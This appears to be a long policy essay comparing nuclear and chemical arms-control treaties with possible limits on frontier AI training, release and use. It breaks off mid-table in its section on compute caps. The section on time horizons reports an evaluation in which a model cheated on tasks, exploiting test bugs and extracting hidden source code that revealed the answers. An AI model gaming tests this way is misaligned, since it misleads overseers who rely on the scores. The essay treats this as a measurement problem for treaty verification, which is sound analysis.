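# Limiting the training, release and use of frontier AI when its capability cannot be counted

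## What arms control limits, and how a frontier AI model comes to exist

In arms control, states agree to restrict the weapons they develop, build, test, hold or use. The best-known agreements depend on counting weapons such as battleships or missile launchers, and they set a limit that is sometimes zero. Inspectors have much less to count with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model is a computer file that anyone who holds it can copy, and what the model can do depends on hardware, software and training methods that change from year to year. What can an agreement restrict if the capability its parties fear cannot be counted?

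Past arms control treaties have limited different things. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts them by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from access to the underlying technology to use in war. For AI, it helps to separate limits on objects from limits on actions. A possession ban forbids a state from having a given object, and a stock ceiling caps the number it may have. Limits on testing and use are activity limits, which restrict what a state may do regardless of what it already holds.

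### Bans on possession

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or keep germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectorate. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain part of the reason. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold valuable commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Diplomats negotiated over a verification protocol, but the talks failed amid disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. The Soviet Union, one of the convention's original parties, ran a large secret biological weapons programme for well over a decade after signing it.

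Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague sends inspectors to declared plants and stores. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of agent. That total covers only what members declared. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stock and went on using chemical weapons.

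The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that promise largely by accounting for nuclear material in civilian plants. Its inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a device in 2006. Nearly all the other members without nuclear weapons have kept their promise.

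Most states have renounced chemical weapons, but the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, which are far more destructive. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the difference to military value, because nuclear weapons do something for their owners that nothing else does, and states most readily give up weapons they can do without. If that is right, a ban on possessing advanced AI starts at a disadvantage, since armies and businesses both expect a great deal from it.

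### Ceilings on stocks

The five powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 wanted to avoid a costly building race, so they limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty listed by name the ships that each navy had to scrap, according to the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It. There were no inspections, but battleships take years to build in shipyards that foreign attachés can watch, and the parties reported the main dimensions of each new ship to one another. The ceiling held for more than a decade, though the navies competed in heavy cruisers, for which the treaty set no total. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

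New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, took effect in 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, including those out of service. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the treaty capped out-of-service launchers to prevent a breakout, in which a party leaves or breaks an agreement and reaches the forbidden capability before others can respond.

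The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists several methods used together to check compliance: satellites, 18 on-site inspections a year, exchanges of data and notifications, and recordings of flight data from up to five missile launches a year. In one type of inspection, the inspectors chose a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The inspectors could therefore confirm the number of warheads while learning little else about the weapon.

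This worked for years. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications by the time the Covid pandemic interrupted the visits in 2020. American officials say that both met the limits by 2018, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The checks then broke down while the treaty was still in force. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) records that Russia blocked inspections from 2022 and stopped sending the required data and notifications after it declared the treaty suspended in February 2023. New START expired in February 2026. When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks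 but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Limits on use

Before the First World War, states had outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre note that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, complied with the letter of that rule because the gas came out of canisters. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited any use of poison gas or bacteriological weapons in war, but left states free to make and store both.

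The protocol had no inspectors and relied mostly on victims to notice violations and on the threat of retaliation to deter them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that it would no longer bind them if another country broke it, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War. Italy had used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, both against enemies with little ability to retaliate in kind. This fits a finding by the political scientist James Morrow, summarised by Lamberth and Scharre. He studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other.

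Restraint of this sort can also end by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the Blitz followed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that simple, complete bans survive war better than rules that permit a weapon against some targets but not others. They allow an exception for the complicated American–Soviet missile treaties, which needed only two parties and restricted what each built in peacetime.

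A later rule, the international protocol on blinding lasers, prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and so far states have complied. It is interesting for AI because it sets no limit on a laser's power and involves no technical measurement.

### Limits on testing, and the quarrel over three inspections or seven

A limit on nuclear testing takes effect earlier, while a weapon is still in development. A state forbidden to set off a nuclear device can keep the warheads it has, but it will find it hard to trust a new design.

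The first attempt was a moratorium. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union declared that it would stop nuclear testing if the United States and Britain did the same. All three stopped seven months later, after hurrying through many more tests, and the pause lasted nearly three years, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a history from the American research organisation CNA. Meanwhile their diplomats in Geneva tried to write a permanent treaty but could not agree on how to check compliance. Explosions in the open air scatter radioactive debris across borders, but underground explosions send out tremors that the seismology of the day could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious events.

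In August 1960 Moscow proposed three inspections a year under a test ban, while the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, held that more than three would amount to spying. His negotiators also wanted a veto over inspection and a three-man body in place of the single administrator the West proposed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On 30 August 1961 Moscow announced that it was testing again. President Kennedy ordered underground tests six days later, after three Soviet explosions, and in 1962 the United States ran a series of tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. By then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of three inspections.

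The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought both leaders back to the subject, and a misunderstanding soon followed. In December, Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two to four inspections, which he believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered in conversation with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. He and the deputy minister had met informally, without an interpreter.

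Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), sent on 28 December 1962, pointed out that eight to ten inspections was a large step down from the earlier American demand for 12 to 20. It also shows that much of the dispute was about where inspections and seismic stations would be. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones. Kennedy answered that a tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious, so inspectors had to be able to go there too. Khrushchev had offered three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, called "black boxes" in the correspondence. Kennedy objected that all three were outside the most active zones, so they would help to detect tremors but do little to identify them as earthquakes. In January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but he still thought inspections unnecessary in principle and would grant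 two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.

By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections a year. In a joint letter that April, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They suggested a quota spread over several years instead of an annual one. They also described a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and leave the procedures for later, while the two Western governments would not settle on a number until they knew how an inspection would work. Conceding either point without getting a finished treaty in return looked like a loss.

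War on the Rocks treats the two figures as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, since no seismologist had produced either. That is mostly persuasive, though science did influence the American figure somewhat. Research in 1962 had lowered American estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions, which made it easier to ask for fewer visits.

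On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British representative, Lord Hailsham, that he would permit no inspections at all. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, the two men saw no use in arguing and said that their governments would accept a ban in three environments without inspection as a first step. The Americans and British already had a draft from August 1962 that banned tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. It left out underground tests, which, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, removed the need for the on-site visits that worried the Kremlin. On 18 July, during the talks, Harriman cabled home his theory that Khrushchev wanted a test ban at that moment because he was preoccupied with his quarrel with the Chinese Communists, and a treaty that most other countries joined would isolate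 the Chinese. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful explosions, and the Soviet Union accepted a clause on withdrawal. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, the U.S. Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. In August 1963, before the Senate had voted on it, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were already preparing higher-yield underground tests.

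In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the yield of underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield was hard to measure from a distance. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists replied that the rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted shock waves better than the rock in Nevada, so the same tremor meant a smaller explosion. The treaty was not ratified until 1990, after the two sides had agreed that each could measure the other's larger explosions on site. A cap on AI training raises a similar problem, because the computation that an inspector can measure is only a stand-in for the capability that governments worry about.

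The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 stations and laboratories, detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet the treaty has never entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. Most nuclear powers have observed it anyway. In this case the monitoring technology matured well ahead of political agreement, whereas in 1963 the instruments were weak enough for both governments to argue about them.

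### From chips to a released model

A frontier AI model comes into existence in stages, and a rule could apply at each of them.

To train a large model, developers first need chips that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, is a common reference point for comparing these chips. Engineers measure the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An H100 can reach just under 10^15 FLOP/s at a numerical precision common in training. To add up a mixed stock of chips, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data with other chips.

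A data centre houses thousands of these chips and supplies their power, cooling and networking. Governments could regulate chip sales, require owners to register their chips, or require data centre owners to report their sites to the body that verifies the agreement, making them declared facilities. Chips are the last thing in the process that inspectors could count as New START inspectors counted launchers. But the count would show only what a state could do. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, according to War on the Rocks.

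The other raw material is data, in the form of text, computer code, images and sound. Developers collect it from the internet, buy it under licence or generate it with existing models. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Since anyone can copy a dataset without leaving much trace, a rule that limited only data would be hard to enforce.

A training run is the computation that turns chips and data into a model. At the start the model is a large set of random numbers. The software feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to make the error smaller, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. The numbers at the end of the process are the weights. They are the trained model itself, and they fit in a file. For common designs a simple formula gives the approximate cost:

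C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights used for each token, and D the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training data needs about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If each H100 runs at a realistic 40 per cent of its top speed, 1,000 of them finish the job in about five weeks, and 10,000 in three and a half days. A rule at this stage could require a developer to declare a large run in advance, or set a training cap, which forbids runs above a stated FLOP total.

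After this first and usually largest stage, the model continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then give it further training, called post-training. They show it examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks in mathematics, programming or conversation while software strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training can add a lot of skill with a modest amount of computation, so the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It sets a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for a post-training run, compared with 10^24 FLOP for a training run. Any such rule needs to define a run carefully, because a developer could stop a run, save the weights, start again, and present one long run as several short ones.

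The company now has a working model, and its staff can use it before anyone outside knows it exists. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. It takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from the model in the example takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and six billion such answers take as much computation as the training run. Staff may use the model to write software or to help with research on its successor. A rule that applied only at release would not cover this internal use. Governments could instead restrict internal use directly, or require tests before it begins.

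Testing serves a different purpose for AI than for nuclear weapons. A government bans nuclear tests to keep its rivals from finding out whether a new design works. Evaluators test an AI model to find out whether it is dangerous, such as whether it can break into computer networks or help someone make a pathogen, and most rules would require these tests. A training run is more like a nuclear test, but even that comparison is loose, because a nuclear explosion destroys the device, while a training run produces a model that its owner can use and copy indefinitely.

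Release can take two main forms. A company may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, where it can watch what they do, refuse some requests and shut off an account. Or it may publish the weights, after which anybody with enough hardware can run the model, alter it by further training and pass it on, and nobody can recall it. Gated release falls between the two, making a model available only after a check or only to approved users. Even when a model stays on its owner's servers, a rival can copy some of its ability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Once customers have access to a model, rules can limit only how it is used, including which tasks customers may give it and which tools or networks it may operate.

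### The position in December 2026

No treaty in force in December 2026 appears to limit how large a training run may be. The heads of leading AI companies have signed an accord to supervise themselves (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). A French-led declaration on AI safety, whose backers include governments and companies, is non-binding (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). China Daily reported in July that an agreement on a global AI organisation had been signed (*Agreement on global AI organization signed*, 2026), but founding an organisation does not by itself cap training. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that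 their presidents also reached an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement after the meeting included it, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. UN-backed talks in Geneva had sought firm rules on autonomous weapons, but on 21 November the delegates settled on two more years of discussion (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

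## Why AI capability cannot be counted like warheads

Governments cannot limit AI capability by imitating New START, the most familiar way to restrain rival AI powers, in which they would agree on a number and send inspectors to check that nobody exceeds it. A stock ceiling needs a discrete unit that is expensive to duplicate and whose number tracks the danger. AI capability has no such unit, so governments cannot write a ceiling that they would all read the same way, and inspectors could not check one.

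### What a ceiling needs from its unit

Warheads meet these conditions fairly well. An inspector can tell where one warhead ends and the next begins. Building another takes scarce material and a specialised factory, so a count made in March is still roughly right in June. A state with 1,550 warheads can also do more damage than a state with 300. The count need not match the danger exactly. Both governments accepted New START's rule that each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

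A ceiling can limit a continuous quantity as well as a count of discrete units. The Washington Naval Treaty limited tonnage, and this worked because two navies measuring the same ship would get about the same figure. The treaty helped by defining standard displacement as that of a ship ready for sea but without fuel. A ceiling therefore needs a unit that all parties would count or measure alike. The units must also add up, as tons do, to give a total that can be limited.

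The two obvious things to count in AI are the model itself, meaning the file of weights, and some measure of what the model can do.

### Copying the weights

The model in the earlier example, with 100 billion weights, takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in under three minutes. The copy works exactly as well as the original, which took 1,000 H100s about five weeks to train.

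Lamberth and Scharre recount that Meta tried to limit access to its language model LLaMA, but the weights leaked onto the message board 4chan. After such a leak, nobody can count the copies.

Even an accurate count of model copies would be a poor measure of a state's power, because extra copies add nothing without chips to run them. A state with a thousand copies and enough chips to run one is no stronger than a state with one copy and the same chips.

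### One file, several levels of ability

What a given set of weights can do depends partly on how much computing power its owner has to run the model. A developer can let the model reason for longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 1 per cent of attempts, and an automatic test shows at once whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Repeated attempts usually help much less when good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

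Capability also depends on the tools a model can use. A model that can run code, search its own records or operate other software will finish jobs that it could not finish working from text alone.

Post-training can also raise a model's ability, and a run of 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s only about three days. Lamberth and Scharre point out that where the difference between a permitted and a forbidden capability lies in software, a state can update the software after the inspectors leave. Such an update can be made faster than a factory can produce new missiles.

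### Distillation

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without copying the stronger model's file. A developer trains the weaker model to imitate the stronger one's answers, and so avoids much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger one.

Training a small model on a larger one's answers can take little computation. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens. By a rough estimate, training an existing model of 10 billion weights on them takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in under two days. That is less than a thousandth of the post-training threshold in the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Whether a million answers would be enough depends on the skill, and the small model usually ends up with a narrower or less reliable version of what the larger one can do.

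This is a problem for activity limits as well as ceilings. A training cap aimed at large runs would not cover such a small one. Gated release might not stop it either, because an approved user can collect answers through ordinary access, and the questions may look like any other customer's. A register of known weights would miss the new model because its weights would not match any on the list.

Developers can make distillation harder by limiting how many questions each account can ask, watching for odd patterns of questions, and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. In a safety document that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for its GPT-6.2 models. If someone still distils a model that a treaty counts as one unit, the copy might deserve to count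 as 0.9 of a unit for programming and 0.3 for biology, and the parties would have to agree on both figures.

### The same model on 1,000 chips and on 100,000

Two states could both hold the weights of the 100-billion-weight model and still differ in AI capability, if one had 1,000 H100s to run it on and the other had 100,000.

The two states are equal if we count models, but the larger state can get far more work done. At 40 per cent of top speed, the smaller state's chips produce about 2,000 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, and the larger state's produce about 200,000. Real systems usually run less efficiently when answering than when training, but this affects both states alike. A job that takes the larger state a month would take the smaller one more than eight years.

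The comparison changes again if it measures how hard a problem each state can solve. The two are equal on an easy problem, since one attempt is enough. If the smaller state can make one attempt at the programming problem described above before a deadline, and the larger state can make a hundred, their chances of solving it are 1 per cent and 63 per cent. Without a deadline, the smaller state can eventually make a hundred attempts too and have the same chance.

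Now suppose the smaller state distils its model into one that needs a hundredth of the computation per answer and does almost as well at the work its neighbour fears, such as finding flaws in other people's software. Until the larger state distils its own model in the same way, the two can do equal amounts of that work, although neither has gained or lost a chip.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power. This suggests that better models and more chips can partly substitute for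 each other. To compare states under a ceiling on capability, regulators would need a rate of exchange between the two, but a survey of one firm's staff is a poor basis for setting it.

### Three time horizons for one model

Governments might limit the measured ability of models instead of counting them, much as the Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of warships. Measurements made in 2026 show why this would be difficult.

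METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June. METR measmures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It got three values for the same model: about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours.

The gap comes from how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, well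 outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gives 71 hours but removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours.

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. Its usual rule makes sense for judging whether a model can do the work it was given, but a government worried about cyberattacks might regard breaking into a hidden test as a dangerous skill. If a treaty set a ceiling of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under it on two of the estimates and over it on the third. METR did conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but it based this partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, and an arms inspector would be reluctant to rely on figures from the party under inspection.

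### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In the second case, the difference comes from the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple but unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, on games that ARC Prize keeps out of general circulation.

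A model plays these games through a harness, the program that shows it each position, stores its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when a game runs long.

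OpenAI had already found that these features mattered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later showed a large gap too.

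The amount of reasoning that testers allow can also change the score. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at the "low" setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2 per cent, higher than at "low". The setting hardly mattered on the Provider Adapter, where every score was above 96 per cent.

A harness from a third company may have raised another model's score just as sharply. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The harness let the model search a log of the game and write its own scripts, and the model wrote 734 over 25 games. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the 25 games appear to be the public ones, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

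TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that press coverage set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW says its own coverage did the same.

A treaty could prescribe one harness, as the Washington treaty prescribed displacement without fuel, to give the parties a figure they could reproduce. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for fair comparison. But while naval architects can calculate a ship's weight with fuel, nobody can similarly calculate what a model will do in a better harness, and in a crisis a state would use the best harness it had.

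### Why one number is not enough

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. OpenAI reports that agents inside the company succeeded on their own in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of attempts at writing the code that serves models to users.

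Tests may also favour the work that is easiest to test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle in real research at OpenAI and Google. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. One required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

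The tests are still useful for ranking models. On ARC Prize's official harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 and Astra 62.7, and few people would dispute that order. But a ceiling also requires adding up what each state holds. Two 30,000-ton battleships make 60,000 tons, but ten models that can each handle an 11-hour task are not equivalent to one that can handle a 110-hour task.

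### Chips, registers and pathogens

Inspectors can count chips, at least in principle, and a ceiling on chips would be a true stock ceiling. Lamberth and Scharre think chip controls could work even if some chips slipped through, because a violator would need to assemble a great many of them. Cold War treaties set a precedent for limiting something visible in place of the thing that causes worry. Several restricted whole classes of missile because it was harder to check which missiles carried nuclear warheads. But a limit on chips restricts how much computing a state can do, and the capability it gets from that computing can vary a great deal, as the two imaginary states show.

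Registering weights and keeping them under guard would not let governments count copies reliably either. Each registered file could have a hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents, and an inspector could recalculate it to confirm that the file was the one on the list. A match would prove that this copy exists, but not that it is the only one. Changing a single weight would give an unregistered copy a different hash, so a search for the registered hash would miss it. Good security helps against thieves, but in a treaty the party under suspicion is usually the owner, who already has access to the weights.

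Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that would alert inspectors to any change in a military system's software. But they warn that a routine update on the eve of a conflict could look like a breach.

Guarded weights do give a government some control over its own companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an essay by the security researcher Muhammad Amir published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Anthropic also observed that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order, so shutting off one firm's models left the ability available elsewhere.

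The Biological Weapons Convention poses a harder objection to the claim that copying defeats arms control, because it bans pathogens as weapons even though a laboratory can grow billions of bacteria from a small sample overnight. The treaty still makes sense because its members need to recognise a forbidden agent or programme, but do not have to agree on how many bacteria each may keep. The protocol on blinding lasers likewise identifies a weapon by what its makers designed it to do.

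The difficulty of counting AI capability does not rule out a ban on possession, because even one forbidden copy would violate it. The parties must still be able to define what is banned, which is a serious difficulty with a general-purpose model because the same weights may help one user repair software and another attack it. Even a clear prohibition can fail when nobody inspects, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

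### What the argument rules out

The argument rules out any treaty clause that caps the units of AI capability each party may hold. It also rules out arrangements that depend on such a total, including fixed ratios between the powers like those of 1922, certified parity, or a mutual promise to halve capability. Governments could still agree that each may keep five frontier models, and they would all understand the clause, but inspectors could not confirm the number, and it would be a poor measure of what any party could do.

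Although AI capability cannot be counted like warheads, governments could still cap chips, ban a system that they can define, or limit activities through training caps, conditions on release, and rules for testing and use. They could also use a test result to trigger further checks, since this does not require adding scores together. Each of these measures has its own verification problems.

In a piece published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir argues that nuclear arms control offers AI a model for rules but not for enforcement, because nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor. That is a fair description of finished weights on a disk, but it is less convincing about the training run that produces them, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Lamberth and Scharre think controls on computing power work best at the training stage, since using a finished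 model generally takes much less computing power.

The argument also depends on current technology. If engineers could tie a model's weights to particular chips, so that a copied file was useless on any others, a working copy would cost as much as the hardware it ran on. Inspectors could then count the machines able to run a given model, although two states with the same number of machines might still differ in their harnesses, tools and users' skill.

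## Caps on the computing power of a training run

Governments that cannot count AI capability could instead set a training cap, which limits the total FLOP used in each training run. The cap would not limit how many chips a developer owns or how many runs it carries out.

A cap has to define what counts as an operation. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so an H100 chip can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations in an hour as 16-bit ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, contains a draft treaty that is meant to stop progress towards AI far better than people at all mental work. The treaty would count the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. In *Training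 Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) prefer to count operations of every kind, because developers might one day move from floating-point numbers to whole numbers.

A cap on processing rate limits FLOP per second, and therefore the size of a chip cluster. Even a small cluster can reach any total number of FLOP if it runs for long enough, so a rate cap mainly delays large training runs. At 40 per cent of top speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, and 10,000 H100s would take almost eight years.

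Several laws also use a FLOP total, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. A developer that fulfils those duties may train a model of any size. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can also try to show that the model does not pose such a risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies above 10^26 operations. Developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

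### Two ways to calculate the total

The formula given earlier starts from the design of the model, with N active weights and D training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per weight to process a token (one multiplication and one addition) and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the weight.

Only a model's active weights, the ones it uses for a given token, count towards the computing power of its training run. Many recent models use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the weights would make that figure 18 times as high.

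The other formula starts from the hardware:

C = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100, an older chip with a top speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full utilisation.

Take a model with 400 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The design formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. On 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 105 days, and the hardware formula gives the same total:

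10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (9.1 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25

A developer can use the design formula to forecast the total before the run begins. The hardware formula does not require any knowledge of the model, so an outsider who knows how many chips ran and for how long can compare its result with the developer's figure.

### Why proposed caps differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in several proposals for international agreements. Besides the one by Scher and colleagues, three of them set a cap: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

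| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed | The example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
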